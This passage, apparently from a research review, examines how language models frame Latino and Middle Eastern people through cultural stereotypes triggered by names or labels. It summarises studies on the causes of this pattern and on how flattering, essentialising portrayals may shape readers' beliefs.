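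They also asked the models directly where people with certain names came from. For Mexican and Peruvian names, the models often listed the right country among several possibilities but chose Spain when they could give only one. When giving advice, however, the models made Mexican suggestions two or three times as often as Spanish ones for shared Hispanic names. A user therefore couldn't rely on asking a model what it had assumed.

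Names are also a poor guide to religion. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses Arabic names, including Noor, Amal and Salam, to represent Muslims. Arab Christians use these names too, so a test like this can't show whether a model is reacting to Islam or to the Arabic language.

Researchers' lists of names can also contain mistakes. The "Arab" men in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* include Rajesh (an Indian name), Alain (French) and Darius (Persian). Models misread names as well. Lutz and colleagues used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, but one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

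Even a correct guess about ancestry reveals little about how someone lives. Parents choose a first name before they know what the child will like, and a woman may take the surname Garcia when she marries. A model can't tell from the name María whether a woman whose great-grandparents moved to Ohio cooks tacos every week or never does.

### Why names can both cause and reduce stereotyping

Pawar and colleagues found that names bring cultural assumptions into advice, compared with prompts that gave no cue. Lutz and colleagues found that personas were less stereotyped when the prompt used a surname ("Ms. Garcia") than when it used an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"). These results are compatible because a name can lead to more cultural content than no cue, but less than a label.

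Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 in 100 answers mention Latin American culture when the model has no information about the user, 15 when it has the name María Garcia, and 60 when the user says she is Latina. A researcher could correctly report that names increase stereotyping compared with no information, or that they reduce it compared with a stated identity.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models 1,666 questions, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was in the wrong in a Reddit dispute. The users were of different ages, genders and ethnicities, including Hispanic. When users stated their group in their message, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and trait. When the system prompt (instructions the model receives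 before the user's message) contained only a name, the answers differed significantly in one.

Some of that gap probably comes from where the cue appears, since models tend to respond more to later text. The study also found that a name in the user's message often moved answers further from the no-cue baseline than a label did, but labels produced more differences between groups. So a name can change the advice everyone gets without changing it much more for Hispanic users than for White users.

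These questions had nothing to do with food or clothes, so the study supports the explanation but doesn't test it on the cultural frame. To test that directly, researchers could ask a model the same question about dinner with no cue, with a name and with a label.

### Different cues, different conclusions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (January 2026) found that changing the cue that signals a user's race can reverse the direction of a bias. They tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a stated label, earlier conversations or, for Black users, African American English.

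The researchers measured how each cue changed the answer to each prompt compared with no cue. When two types of cue signalled the same race, their patterns of change had an average correlation of about 0.66. When the same type of cue signalled different races, the correlation was about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of changes more than the race it signalled.

Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine comparisons between Black and White users. In eight of them, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage, both by margins too large to be explained by chance. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time. This figure is a rate of disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

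One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a name with a race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer a user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. This fits the idea that a name is a weaker version of a label. With no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while Llama and OLMo assumed that nearly every user was White, as one would expect if they treat White people as the default.

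Cues also carry other information. A dialect changes the grammar of the question, and an earlier conversation adds new topics. OLMo never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the wording without inferring race.

The study didn't include Latino or Middle Eastern users, but it gives reason to be cautious about results for these groups that rely on only one kind of cue, such as a name or a stated ethnicity. Most evidence on personas comes from prompts that name the group, as do the stories for parents of a stated nationality. That evidence shows how models respond to the word "Latina", but they may respond differently to a user called María who never mentions her background. A company that tests its chatbot only with names could conclude that it treats everyone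 alike, even if users who mention their ethnicity get different answers.

### When the model chooses the name

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) studied the characters that models invented when prompts gave no name or ethnic group. Between August and November 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 very short stories about school, work and relationships in the United States. The stories came from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all long since replaced. Half of the prompts gave one character more power than the other, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

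The researchers estimated the characters' ethnicity by comparing their first names with the names and self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. Those records have no Middle Eastern category, so for that group the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia from countries in the region.

In the stories without an imbalance, between 71% and 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and topic. Middle Eastern and North African names were especially rare, appearing in stories about work only about a fifth as often as the group's share of the population would suggest. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories:

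| Name | Student in a story without an imbalance | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Amira | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |

In 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, Maria was the struggling student in about 18% and the star in about 0.5%. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude alone made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once. Ahmed appeared 82 times in the stories about work and relationships, always in the weaker role. The figures for Amira are too small to support any conclusion.

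Needing help with algebra isn't a cultural trait, so these counts alone aren't evidence of a cultural frame. The plots are more relevant. In one story by Claude, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish, her native language. In one by ChatGPT 4, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" engineering student from Cairo who struggles with English until an American classmate helps him. Both characters' origins help explain their difficulties, and this is the strongest sense in which culture can be a default frame. But the researchers chose these stories as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how many of the 13,580 struggling Marias came from Mexico.

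The prompts may have encouraged such plots. They included the phrase "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", which gives a nationality only to the star and could lead a model to make the other student foreign. That might explain why Ahmed comes from Cairo, but not why the struggling foreigner is so often named Maria and so rarely comes from a country like Sweden.

More recently, the AI testing company Giskard (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found over 1,500 associations between demographic traits that appeared more often than they should. However, each prompt specified one trait of the character, so the study doesn't show who current models cast as the struggling student when the prompt leaves the character's traits open.

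## Why do models reach for culture?

Language models learn from human writing, so their focus on culture most likely comes from how people already write about Latinos and Middle Eastern people. Prompt wording, preference tuning, a tendency to give typical answers and gaps in models' knowledge could each add to it. Several of these explanations may be true at once, because some explain why the theme is culture and others explain why it appears so often.

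### What writers mention and what they leave out

Writers who mention a person's ethnicity only when the person isn't White give a model uneven examples to learn from. The word "Latina" then appears mostly in texts where being Latina matters to the story, while most texts about White people never call them White. Photo captions are a good place to check for this habit, because the writer can see everyone in the picture and chooses what to mention.

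*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) examines captions that people wrote for COCO, a large collection of photographs. The caption writers mentioned race for an estimated 0.03% of people who appeared White and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, an 18-fold difference. When they called someone White, they also mentioned a person of another race in the same caption 27% of the time.

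Dutch and German speakers do this too. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 photographs. The Dutch and German writers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English writers did the same, with only five exceptions.

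Different details seem worth mentioning to different writers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite an earlier project in which English-speaking writers mentioned that a woman taking a photograph was Asian, while Chinese writers mentioned that she was middle-aged.

Models do pick up the asymmetry. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, can choose between the captions "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". According to *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), it preferred the caption without a race for 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces in three sets of images. For Black and Asian faces, it tended to prefer the caption that named the race. The default isn't absolute, since CLIP preferred "white person" for most of the White faces in the third set.

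These habits could explain why a model leaves out a White accountant's heritage, but not why it adds music to its description of a Latina accountant and a desert to that of a Middle Eastern one. Those details depend on what people have written about each group.

### Orientalism, tropicalism and the screen

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western writers had created an imaginary "Orient". According to the summary in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026), these writers relied on fixed images of the region, such as exoticism and sameness, instead of engaging with the differences among its people. They portrayed the Orient as ancient and religious, and the West as modern and rational. This helped to justify empire, since a place that supposedly never changed could seem to need outsiders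 to run it. A model trained on the books Said criticised would be exposed to many descriptions of deserts and elders, but very few of modern professionals such as accountants in Amman.

American films and television added their own images of Arabs and Muslims. Jack Shaheen surveyed more than 900 Hollywood films and found that most showed Arabs as villains. In *Arabs and Muslims in the Media* (2012), Evelyn Alsultany studied the more sympathetic characters who appeared after the 11 September 2001 attacks, such as the patriotic Arab American who helps catch terrorists. Cheng and colleagues cite the book among works that criticise positive but uniform portrayals, which can look antiracist while relying on the same logic as racism.

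Tropicalism is a similar tradition of portraying Latin America. A well-known example is Carmen Miranda, the Hollywood star of the 1940s who sang and danced in hats piled with fruit. Media scholars such as Isabel Molina-Guzmán have criticised such portrayals for sexualising Latina women and making them seem alike. GPT-4's personas use words that would also describe Miranda's film roles, such as "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curves".

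The resemblance is close, but it doesn't show which texts a model learned from. It is also selective, because the models' Middle Eastern personas are hospitable and devout, not the villains Shaheen found. If models simply repeated their training text, some of those villains should appear.

Researchers could test inheritance more directly with OLMo, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's training text. They could count how many passages introducing a Latina or Egyptian person mention heritage, then compare that share with the share in OLMo's descriptions. Similar shares would suggest that inheritance is enough to explain the pattern. If OLMo's share were much higher, something else must be amplifying the emphasis on heritage.

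### How psychologists explain behaviour

Long before language models existed, people, including experts, used culture to explain what minorities do. Causadias, Vitriol and Atkin (2018), in *Do We Overemphasize the Role of Culture*, looked for this habit among American psychologists. They call it the cultural (mis)attribution bias, a tendency to explain the behaviour of minorities by their culture and that of White people by their individual psychology.

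The researchers found 217 US studies, published in five leading journals from 2005 to 2014, that named culture, ethnicity or race in the title, abstract or keywords. They paired each with a random article from the same issue that didn't. Minorities made up 44% of the participants in the first group and 31% in the second, compared with 36% of the US population. This is weak evidence of bias, since anyone comparing ethnic groups has to recruit minorities. Stronger evidence is that 51% of the articles in the second group gave no clear ethnic breakdown of their participants, compared with 22% in the first.

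The researchers then ran an experiment with 361 psychology professors. Each professor read two research proposals, one about how culture influences behaviour and thinking and one about how personality influences the way people regulate their emotions. They randomly assigned each proposal a sample that was either all White or all from minorities. The professors rated how appropriate each sample was on a five-point scale.

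The professors rated the minority sample about 0.6 points higher than the White one for the study of culture, and the White sample about 0.5 points higher for the study of personality. White and minority professors did not differ significantly in this, so the result isn't just people seeing other groups as more cultural than their own.

The gaps were smaller when the researchers asked professors about their own beliefs. They rated culture, ethnicity and race as more influential for minorities than for White people by 0.15 standard deviations, and personality as more influential for White people by 0.26. They thought their colleagues were more biased, with a gap of 0.51 for culture.

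*The cultural (mis)attribution bias in developmental psychology in the United States* (2018), by the same three researchers, repeats the work with 640 articles and a new group of professors who study child development. These professors preferred a minority sample for the study of culture by about 0.8 points, up from the earlier experiment.

None of these professors had to describe a person, and the researchers' examples of minorities include Latinos but not Middle Eastern people. The two studies show that psychologists already favoured cultural explanations for minorities' behaviour, even though their field tries to explain behaviour carefully. The studies can't show that models learned this from psychologists.

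### The prompt as a request

Another explanation is the wording of the user's request. Under Grice's maxim of relation, speakers should say only what is relevant, so a cooperative writer asked to describe a Latina accountant may conclude that her being Latina is relevant and write about it.

Models may also mention culture because they have little else to write about. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that people paid to describe photographs sometimes mention ethnicity because the picture is dull and their work might be rejected if it is too general. A model given only the words "a Hispanic woman" has even less to describe.

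Lutz and colleagues' comparison of prompts supports this explanation. Prompts that used surnames produced fewer marked words, and so did prompts in an interview format, even when the answer to an earlier interview question stated the person's ethnicity outright. Those interview prompts gave the model just as much information about the person's group, but they didn't make the group the subject of the task.

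This can't be the whole explanation, because the request is the same when the prompt is about a White man. GPT-4's distinctive words for White personas include "caucasian" and "european", so the label has some effect, but it doesn't bring up tradition. The list for Hispanic personas still included "roots" and "abuela" when the prompt gave a full profile.

Urman and colleagues ran a larger test in which every label had the same form. Commercial image generators often have a language model rewrite the user's request before drawing, usually without showing the user the new version. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and added a place ("a living room in Italy") in that place's language. They tested 31 combinations of language and place, including Spanish for Mexico, on three systems from OpenAI and Google between January 2025 and April 2026.

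They then measured how much each rewritten prompt that named a place differed from the rewritten version that named none. Adding "in the US" changed the text least, and places outside the West and the English-speaking world changed it far more. This suggests that the rewriting model wasn't simply treating a place name as a request for local colour, since the US should then have changed the text about as much as other places did. The model also added the same narrow, stereotyped vocabulary to prompts on unrelated topics. When the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to image generators that don't rewrite prompts, they found that the rewriting itself caused stereotyping in the pictures.

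Some of the gap may come from language, since the US prompts and the prompts that named no place were both in English. The study also covers scenes and places, not self-descriptions, but it shows that labels of the same form can have very different effects in fairly recent systems.

Researchers could measure the role of the request by testing labels that have nothing to do with ethnicity. A description of "a left-handed accountant", for example, would probably mention smudged ink. If left-handedness took up as much of that description as heritage takes up in one of a Latina accountant, most of the pattern could come from models' habit of writing about whatever the user mentions. The "White" label would then be an exception to that habit.

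### What raters reward

Preference tuning could explain why the villains are missing, since the text that models first learn from contains negative associations with race. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a large collection of training text, lists the words that appear unusually often near phrases such as "black man". The top four for "black" are "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The nearby words were negative on average for every racial group, though least so for "hispanic/latino". News reports that describe suspects by race may be partly responsible, according to the paper.

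The models' personas are almost always positive by comparison. This is partly due to the task, since people also describe themselves fairly positively. Tuning probably contributes too, because raters are unlikely to reward insults.

Models may use positive stereotypes because their training doesn't penalize them. Cheng and colleagues point to a rating guide that OpenAI published in 2022, in which the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". A sentence about a Latina's passion for dancing doesn't denigrate anyone, so it would pass. The researchers present this as a conjecture because the guide wasn't for the models they tested. Alternatively, they suggest that the models may simply reflect modern attitudes. Earlier research had found that Americans' ethnic stereotypes were becoming less negative but more frequent.

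Comparing the same model before and after tuning would help to separate these possibilities. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) makes this comparison for political stereotypes in Llama 2, a model from 2023. The tuned and untuned versions gave the same answer 40% of the time. When they differed, the tuned version tended to exaggerate Republican positions more. Tuning can therefore strengthen a stereotype, though it is meant to make a model more helpful and less harmful. But political positions are quite different from cultural details such as food, so the result may not carry over to ethnic groups.

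Researchers could also examine the reward model, the program that scores answers during tuning in place of a human rater. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, some of them adapted from a collection of stereotypes, to test which answer a reward model scores higher. A similar test for the cultural frame could pair two equally long and warm descriptions of a Latina accountant, one about her heritage and the other about her work. If reward models consistently scored the heritage description higher for Latinas but not for White women, tuning would be adding to the frame. If they scored both descriptions equally, the frame would have to come from somewhere else.

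### Convergence on the typical answer

Models can also exaggerate a theme that is only moderately common in human writing. Suppose that 40% of the texts people write about Latinos focus on heritage, while six other themes, such as work and sport, account for 10% each. A model that reproduced these proportions would write about heritage 40% of the time. But many models favour likely answers more strongly than that. A simple way to represent this is to raise each theme's probability to a power $k$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

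$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}}$$

With $k=3$, heritage gets $0.4^3=0.064$ and each of the other themes gets $0.1^3=0.001$. Heritage's share is then $0.064/(0.064+0.006)$, or about 91%. The model has correctly learned which theme is most common, but a reader of its texts would think that Latinos rarely talk about anything else.

One possible cause is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature of one-third has the effect of $k=3$, but on one word at a time rather than on whole themes. Temperature can't explain the original personas, because Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

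Preference tuning can have the same effect. In a standard form, the ideal tuned model gives an answer a probability proportional to $p\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $p$ is the answer's original probability, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. If raters like answers that sound typical, the reward might rise with $\log p$, even if the raters have no views about Latinos. With $r=\log p$ and $\beta=0.5$, the expression becomes $p^3$, the same power as in the example.

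Lutz and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice survey questions as members of different groups, and found that the answers converged strongly. Llama 3.3 gave a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but real groups are rarely so united. On these questions, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 matched people's answers less well than random guessing did. These two models also used the most marked words and gave the least varied self-descriptions, although five models are too few to establish a link.

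Convergence amplifies only the most common theme. If 60% of texts about Latinos were about work and 40% about heritage, $k=3$ would reduce heritage's share to 23%. So this explanation depends on heritage already being the most common theme in the writing a model draws on. It probably isn't the most common theme in what Latinos write about themselves, since it didn't stand out among the Hispanic participants' words. It would have to be the most common theme in what other people write about them, which would make inherited writing the explanation again.

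### Lack of knowledge

Perhaps models write about heritage because they have learned little else about these groups. A model might be able to mention tamales but not what people in Monterrey complain about at work. The best evidence on this comes from India. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 540 stories set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages. Then 108 people from 71 places across the country checked the stories, each reading ones about a place they knew well.

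Readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. In smaller group discussions earlier in the project, readers had described similar problems in stories by GPT-4. One story combined several dishes that people associate with Amritsar but don't usually eat in the same meal. Another described filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household, but a reader said many people there prefer tea. One participant concluded that the writer could not be from India.

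The researchers turned the mistakes into 1,683 questions to find out whether the models lacked the facts. On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, so in many cases a model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in the story.

These scores somewhat overstate the models' knowledge, because 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which are easier to guess. A question also points to the relevant fact, while a model writing a story has to apply that fact without being asked about it. This difference may be the study's main lesson. For example, a model might correctly answer that Lebanon has a large Christian population and still give every Lebanese woman it describes a headscarf.

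The 88% figure doesn't apply to Latino or Middle Eastern portrayals, because it includes spelling mistakes and illogical plots as well as clichés, and errors were far more common in Indian languages with little training text. Many of the prompts also asked for culture, for example by having a tourist learn a family's traditions, so the stories aren't evidence of how often models bring it up by default.

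The results also give little support to the idea that models portray people through culture because they lack knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, and its stories contained the most cultural details, about 87 each. It got only 4.5% of them wrong, the lowest share of any model. More knowledge seems to have made the details more accurate without reducing their number.

To test the cultural frame in a similar way, researchers could first ask a model which religions people practise in Lebanon and what jobs they do, then have it describe a hundred Lebanese women. If its answers were accurate but nearly all the women were devout Muslims who cooked for large families, teaching it more about Lebanon would probably not help much.

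## What harm can a flattering cultural portrayal do?

If flattering descriptions of Latino or Middle Eastern people do harm, it comes from how often models repeat them and from what people do with them. One argument for harm draws on the psychology of essentialism and has four steps:

1. Texts about a group repeat a few traits.
2. Readers take those traits to be part of the group's nature.
3. Readers come to see the group's members as alike, and as unlike other people.
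4. Unequal treatment of the group starts to seem natural.

A manager who has read many profiles of Latina accountants who put family first could come to think that Latinas in general do, and stop asking which of her own accountants this is true of. When a post opens in London, she might not offer it to any of the Latinas because she assumes they wouldn't want to leave their relatives, and she would probably think she was being considerate.

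Studies of personas have shown that models repeat a few traits. Psychologists have tested parts of the other steps, but mostly with children, invented groups or a stereotype about Black athletes. Applying their results to models' portrayals of Latino or Middle Eastern people therefore takes some guesswork.

### From a few traits to a shared nature

Much of this research concerns generic sentences, which describe a whole category rather than an individual, such as "Latinas put family first." Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) argue in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that people, especially children, infer more from a generic sentence than it states. A child who hears that girls like pink may also conclude that girls are born preferring it and that boys and girls are fundamentally distinct kinds of people.

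In a typical experiment, children look through a 16-page picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Each page shows one Zarpie with a new feature, such as a fear of ladybugs. Some children hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who hear the generic version are more likely to think that Zarpies are born with such traits and can't be otherwise. Researchers have found this effect in children aged 4 to 9 and in adults, and it lasted at least several days.

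Beliefs also affect how people talk. In a 2012 study, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek led some parents to see an unfamiliar group in essentialist terms. Those parents then used more generics when they talked to their children about the group. Essentialist beliefs could spread this way from one generation to the next without anyone stating them.

Generics can also make a trait seem more common than it is. According to Rhodes and colleagues, people accept "Democrats support affirmative action" if they know that 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support it. But people who hear an unfamiliar generic tend to assume it applies to many members of the group. So if 25% of Latinos and 5% of other people danced salsa, a writer could reasonably say that Latinos dance salsa, and a reader might conclude that most do.

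This research applies less well to personas, because most of their sentences are about one person. "I grew up in a big, close family" resembles the sentences about a single Zarpie, which led to less essentialism. Parents who made a larger share of specific remarks, such as "This girl plays football," also tended to have children with less essentialist views of gender. A single persona may therefore do little to make a reader think that Latinas share a nature.

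A persona can still contain generics. Rhodes and colleagues count "As Americans, we drive on the right side of the road" as one, so "As Latinas, we put family first" would also count. They also allow that people might become more essentialist by seeing for themselves that a group has distinctive features. A hundred personas that each describe a devoted grandmother could have that effect even if none made a general claim, but this extends their theory, and the Zarpie experiments did not test it.

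Some evidence suggests that praise for one group affects what people think of another. When a speaker who knew about two invented groups, the Zarpies and the Gorps, told children that Zarpies were good at painting pictures, the children inferred that Gorps were not. They didn't reliably do this when the speaker knew little about the groups. A reader who trusts a chatbot might likewise take praise for Latino warmth as a sign that other people are colder.

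Contradicting a stereotype may not help either. Parents who more often made generic remarks about gender had children with more essentialist beliefs, even when the researchers counted only remarks that went against stereotypes, such as "Girls play football". This is a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that models reduce stereotyping by stressing that Middle Eastern women are independent.

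### Does it matter that the traits are cultural?

Readers may explain a taste for tamales differently from eye colour. *Generics designate kinds but not always essences* (Noyes and Keil, 2019) found that generics increased essentialism, the belief that a group's members share an inner essence, only when they described biological properties. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020) tested 240 American children aged 4 to 9. Generics always led the children to think that a group's traits were not accidental. But the 4- and 5-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while the older children attributed cultural traits to upbringing and biological traits to an inner essence.

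These results weaken the argument for harm. A reader who learns from a persona that Latinos cook tamales, and concludes that their parents taught them how, hasn't essentialised anyone.

Rhodes and colleagues accept that adults tend to see a group's features as innate after hearing generics about biology but not after hearing generics about social traits. They disagree that the same is true of children. In one experiment they describe, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair either because they are born with it or because someone teaches them to paint it. With both explanations, children who heard generics saw the group's traits as more innate and less flexible than children who heard the same explanation about individual Zarpies.

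Part of the dispute is about what counts as essentialism. Rhodes and colleagues distinguish the belief that a category is natural and sharply bounded from the belief that something inside its members, such as blood or genes, causes their traits. They argue that testing only one of these beliefs can't show that generics have no effect on essentialism. A reader could know that nobody inherits a love of salsa and still think Latinos are a fundamentally distinct kind of people.

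People can treat culture, rather than blood or genes, as what determines a person's character. *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism* (Soylu Yalcinkaya, Estrada-Villalta and Adams, 2017) studied cultural essentialism, the belief that each racial group has a fixed culture that permanently shapes its members. The study's questionnaire included the statement "Every racial group has a distinctive, defining culture of their own". Cultural essentialism is closer to the cultural frame than a belief in genes is, particularly when a persona attributes an accountant's discipline to her heritage.

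People who score higher on cultural essentialism also tend to believe more strongly in genetic racial differences. The correlation was 0.36 in a mostly White group of students and 0.47 in a group of people from minorities. These correlations are moderate, so many people hold one belief without the other. The correlations don't show whether stressing culture leads anyone to believe in genetic differences.

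### Do models write in a way that suggests fixed traits?

Psychologists also look for stereotyping in how abstract a description is. "Omar made tea for the plumber" describes one act, while "Omar is hospitable" describes his character. People tend to use more abstract language when someone's behaviour fits a stereotype, a habit called linguistic expectancy bias.

To see whether models do the same, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested six openly available models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They collected stereotypes from a Reddit discussion where people named a stereotype that was true of themselves. The models then wrote short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who is not always on time, or one who hates mice. The models wrote either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a conservative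 or a Baby Boomer.

The models didn't show the expected bias of using more abstract language for stereotypical traits than for their opposites. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), the largest Llama, writing as an assistant, averaged 3.00 for stereotypical traits, 3.03 for their opposites and 3.04 for random traits. The three Qwen models were slightly more concrete about stereotypical traits than about their opposites, the reverse of the prediction. Personas made little difference, and a model writing as a Millennial was no more concrete about Millennials than when writing as someone older or younger.

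Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes, but their results don't show this. The models wrote just as abstractly about a German who hates mice, which is not a stereotype, so they may write this way whatever the subject. The Reddit posts were more concrete, averaging 3.35, compared with 3.06 for the Llama models and 2.92 for the Qwen models. The paper puts the gap between the Reddit posts and the Qwen models at 1.21 points, but its own averages give 0.43. On a separate measure of how specific the words were, models and people scored almost the same.

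The researchers read some of the texts and found that all of those were positive and that some used recurring tropes, such as resilience to hardship in marginalised groups. This finding is closer to the flattering portrayals in the persona studies than the abstraction scores are. The study measured only the texts, so it can't show whether a vague description of a hospitable man makes readers think he is hospitable by nature.

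### Why praise may be harder to resist than insults

People voice fewer negative stereotypes than they used to because norms against prejudice have grown stronger. Siy and Cheryan (2016) note that this change has largely not affected positive stereotypes, which sound like appreciation.

In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) report four studies and a replication on how the stereotype that African Americans are superior athletes affects people who hear it. The claim was especially unlikely to make participants sceptical or put them on their guard. It was also more likely than a negative stereotype, or no stereotype, to strengthen harmful beliefs about Black people, including the belief that differences between groups are natural. According to Medical Xpress (2013), 154 people took part in the study on whether such differences were innate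 or learned.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that flattery can encourage essentialism, but the effect depends on the trait. Athletic ability is physical, so a reader who hears that Black people are better athletes may think of muscles and genes. "Close to her family" doesn't suggest a biological explanation as readily. Words for temperament, such as "passionate" and "fiery", fall in between, since English speakers talk about "hot Latin blood". The experiment is therefore a better guide to those words than to mentions of tamales or headscarves.

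Readers also seem to find model-written people convincing. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salminen and colleagues in which evaluators judged generated personas informative, believable and relatable, although the researchers found biases in their ages and occupations. A reader who finds a persona believable has little reason to question its details.

An experiment could test the whole sequence by having one group read twenty model-written personas of Latinas and another read twenty self-descriptions by Latinas. Both groups would then estimate how many Latinas are religious or close to their families, and say how alike Latinas are and why. If only the first group's answers became more uniform and essentialist, the wording of the personas would be responsible, not just repeated exposure to the label.

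### Does essentialism make inequality seem natural?

Evidence that essentialism causes prejudice is mixed. Soylu Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Williams and Eberhardt that links the belief that race is biological with acceptance of racial inequality. Williams and Eberhardt also found that this belief reduced people's interest in mixing with members of other races. Both effects were generally independent of how prejudiced people were, so someone can feel no hostility towards a group and still accept its disadvantages.

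But their work concerned biology. *Essentialist beliefs about social categories* (Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst, 2000) looked at essentialism more broadly. People rated 40 social categories on nine aspects of it, and their ratings formed two independent dimensions. One was how far they saw a category as a natural kind. The other, entitativity, was how far they saw it as a coherent group whose members share an inner core.

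Cultural portrayals seem more likely to affect entitativity, the perception that a group is coherent, since a set of similar personas suggests coherence without implying anything about genes. Haslam and colleagues found that people thought less highly of categories they saw as more coherent, especially if they also saw them as natural. But they compared categories, and the causation could run the other way, because people may see groups they already look down on as more coherent. They also concluded that essentialism is not a single set of beliefs and doesn't always accompany prejudice.

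Whether essentialism predicts prejudice also depends on what people think the essence explains. *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* examines Black people's beliefs about White people and separates essentialism about bodies from essentialism about behaviour. Only essentialism about behaviour predicted prejudice. A persona's "caramel" skin may therefore matter less than a sentence that attributes a woman's temper or work ethic to her origins.

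Soylu Yalcinkaya and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence, because they measured cultural essentialism directly and included Latinos. In an online survey, they asked 94 White Americans and 76 Americans from other groups about three kinds of policy. These are the correlations between cultural essentialism and support for each:

| Policy | White participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
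| Affirmative action | −0.41 | 0.25 |
| Cultural inclusion, such as shop receipts in several languages | −0.47 | 0.08 |
| Less militarised borders | −0.46 | −0.05 |

White participants who believed more strongly that cultures are fixed were less likely to support any of these policies. Other participants who held this belief more strongly showed more support for affirmative action. They also showed more support for cultural inclusion once the researchers adjusted for age and biological essentialism.

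The researchers suggest that minorities can use the idea of a shared culture to build solidarity and press for equal treatment. They describe Dutch focus groups in which ethnic minority participants argued that the state shouldn't expect them to assimilate because they could never become just like the Dutch. Ethnic Dutch participants used a similar belief about culture to argue for admitting fewer immigrants. The same description of Mexican heritage could likewise strengthen a Mexican American's sense of belonging and make a White reader less willing to support bilingual services.

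The survey is limited because only about 18 of its 170 participants were Latino, and the researchers grouped them with Black, Native American and other participants. Another limit is that people's politics may shape their beliefs about culture, rather than the reverse.

Even if the correlation for White participants were entirely causal, the effect of a portrayal would probably be small. Suppose reading a set of personas raised a White reader's cultural essentialism by 0.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.41, the reader's support for affirmative action would fall by about 0.08 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.41). That change would be too small to notice in one person, but it could matter if a very large audience read similar portrayals.

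### How the people described react

A portrayal can also affect the people it describes, whatever other readers come to believe. Czopp, Kay and Cheryan (2015) review research on both sides in *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* and conclude that positive stereotypes often disrupt relations between people and between groups. These stereotypes can also do some good, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) noted in discussing the review, but their effects on how people get along are mostly negative.

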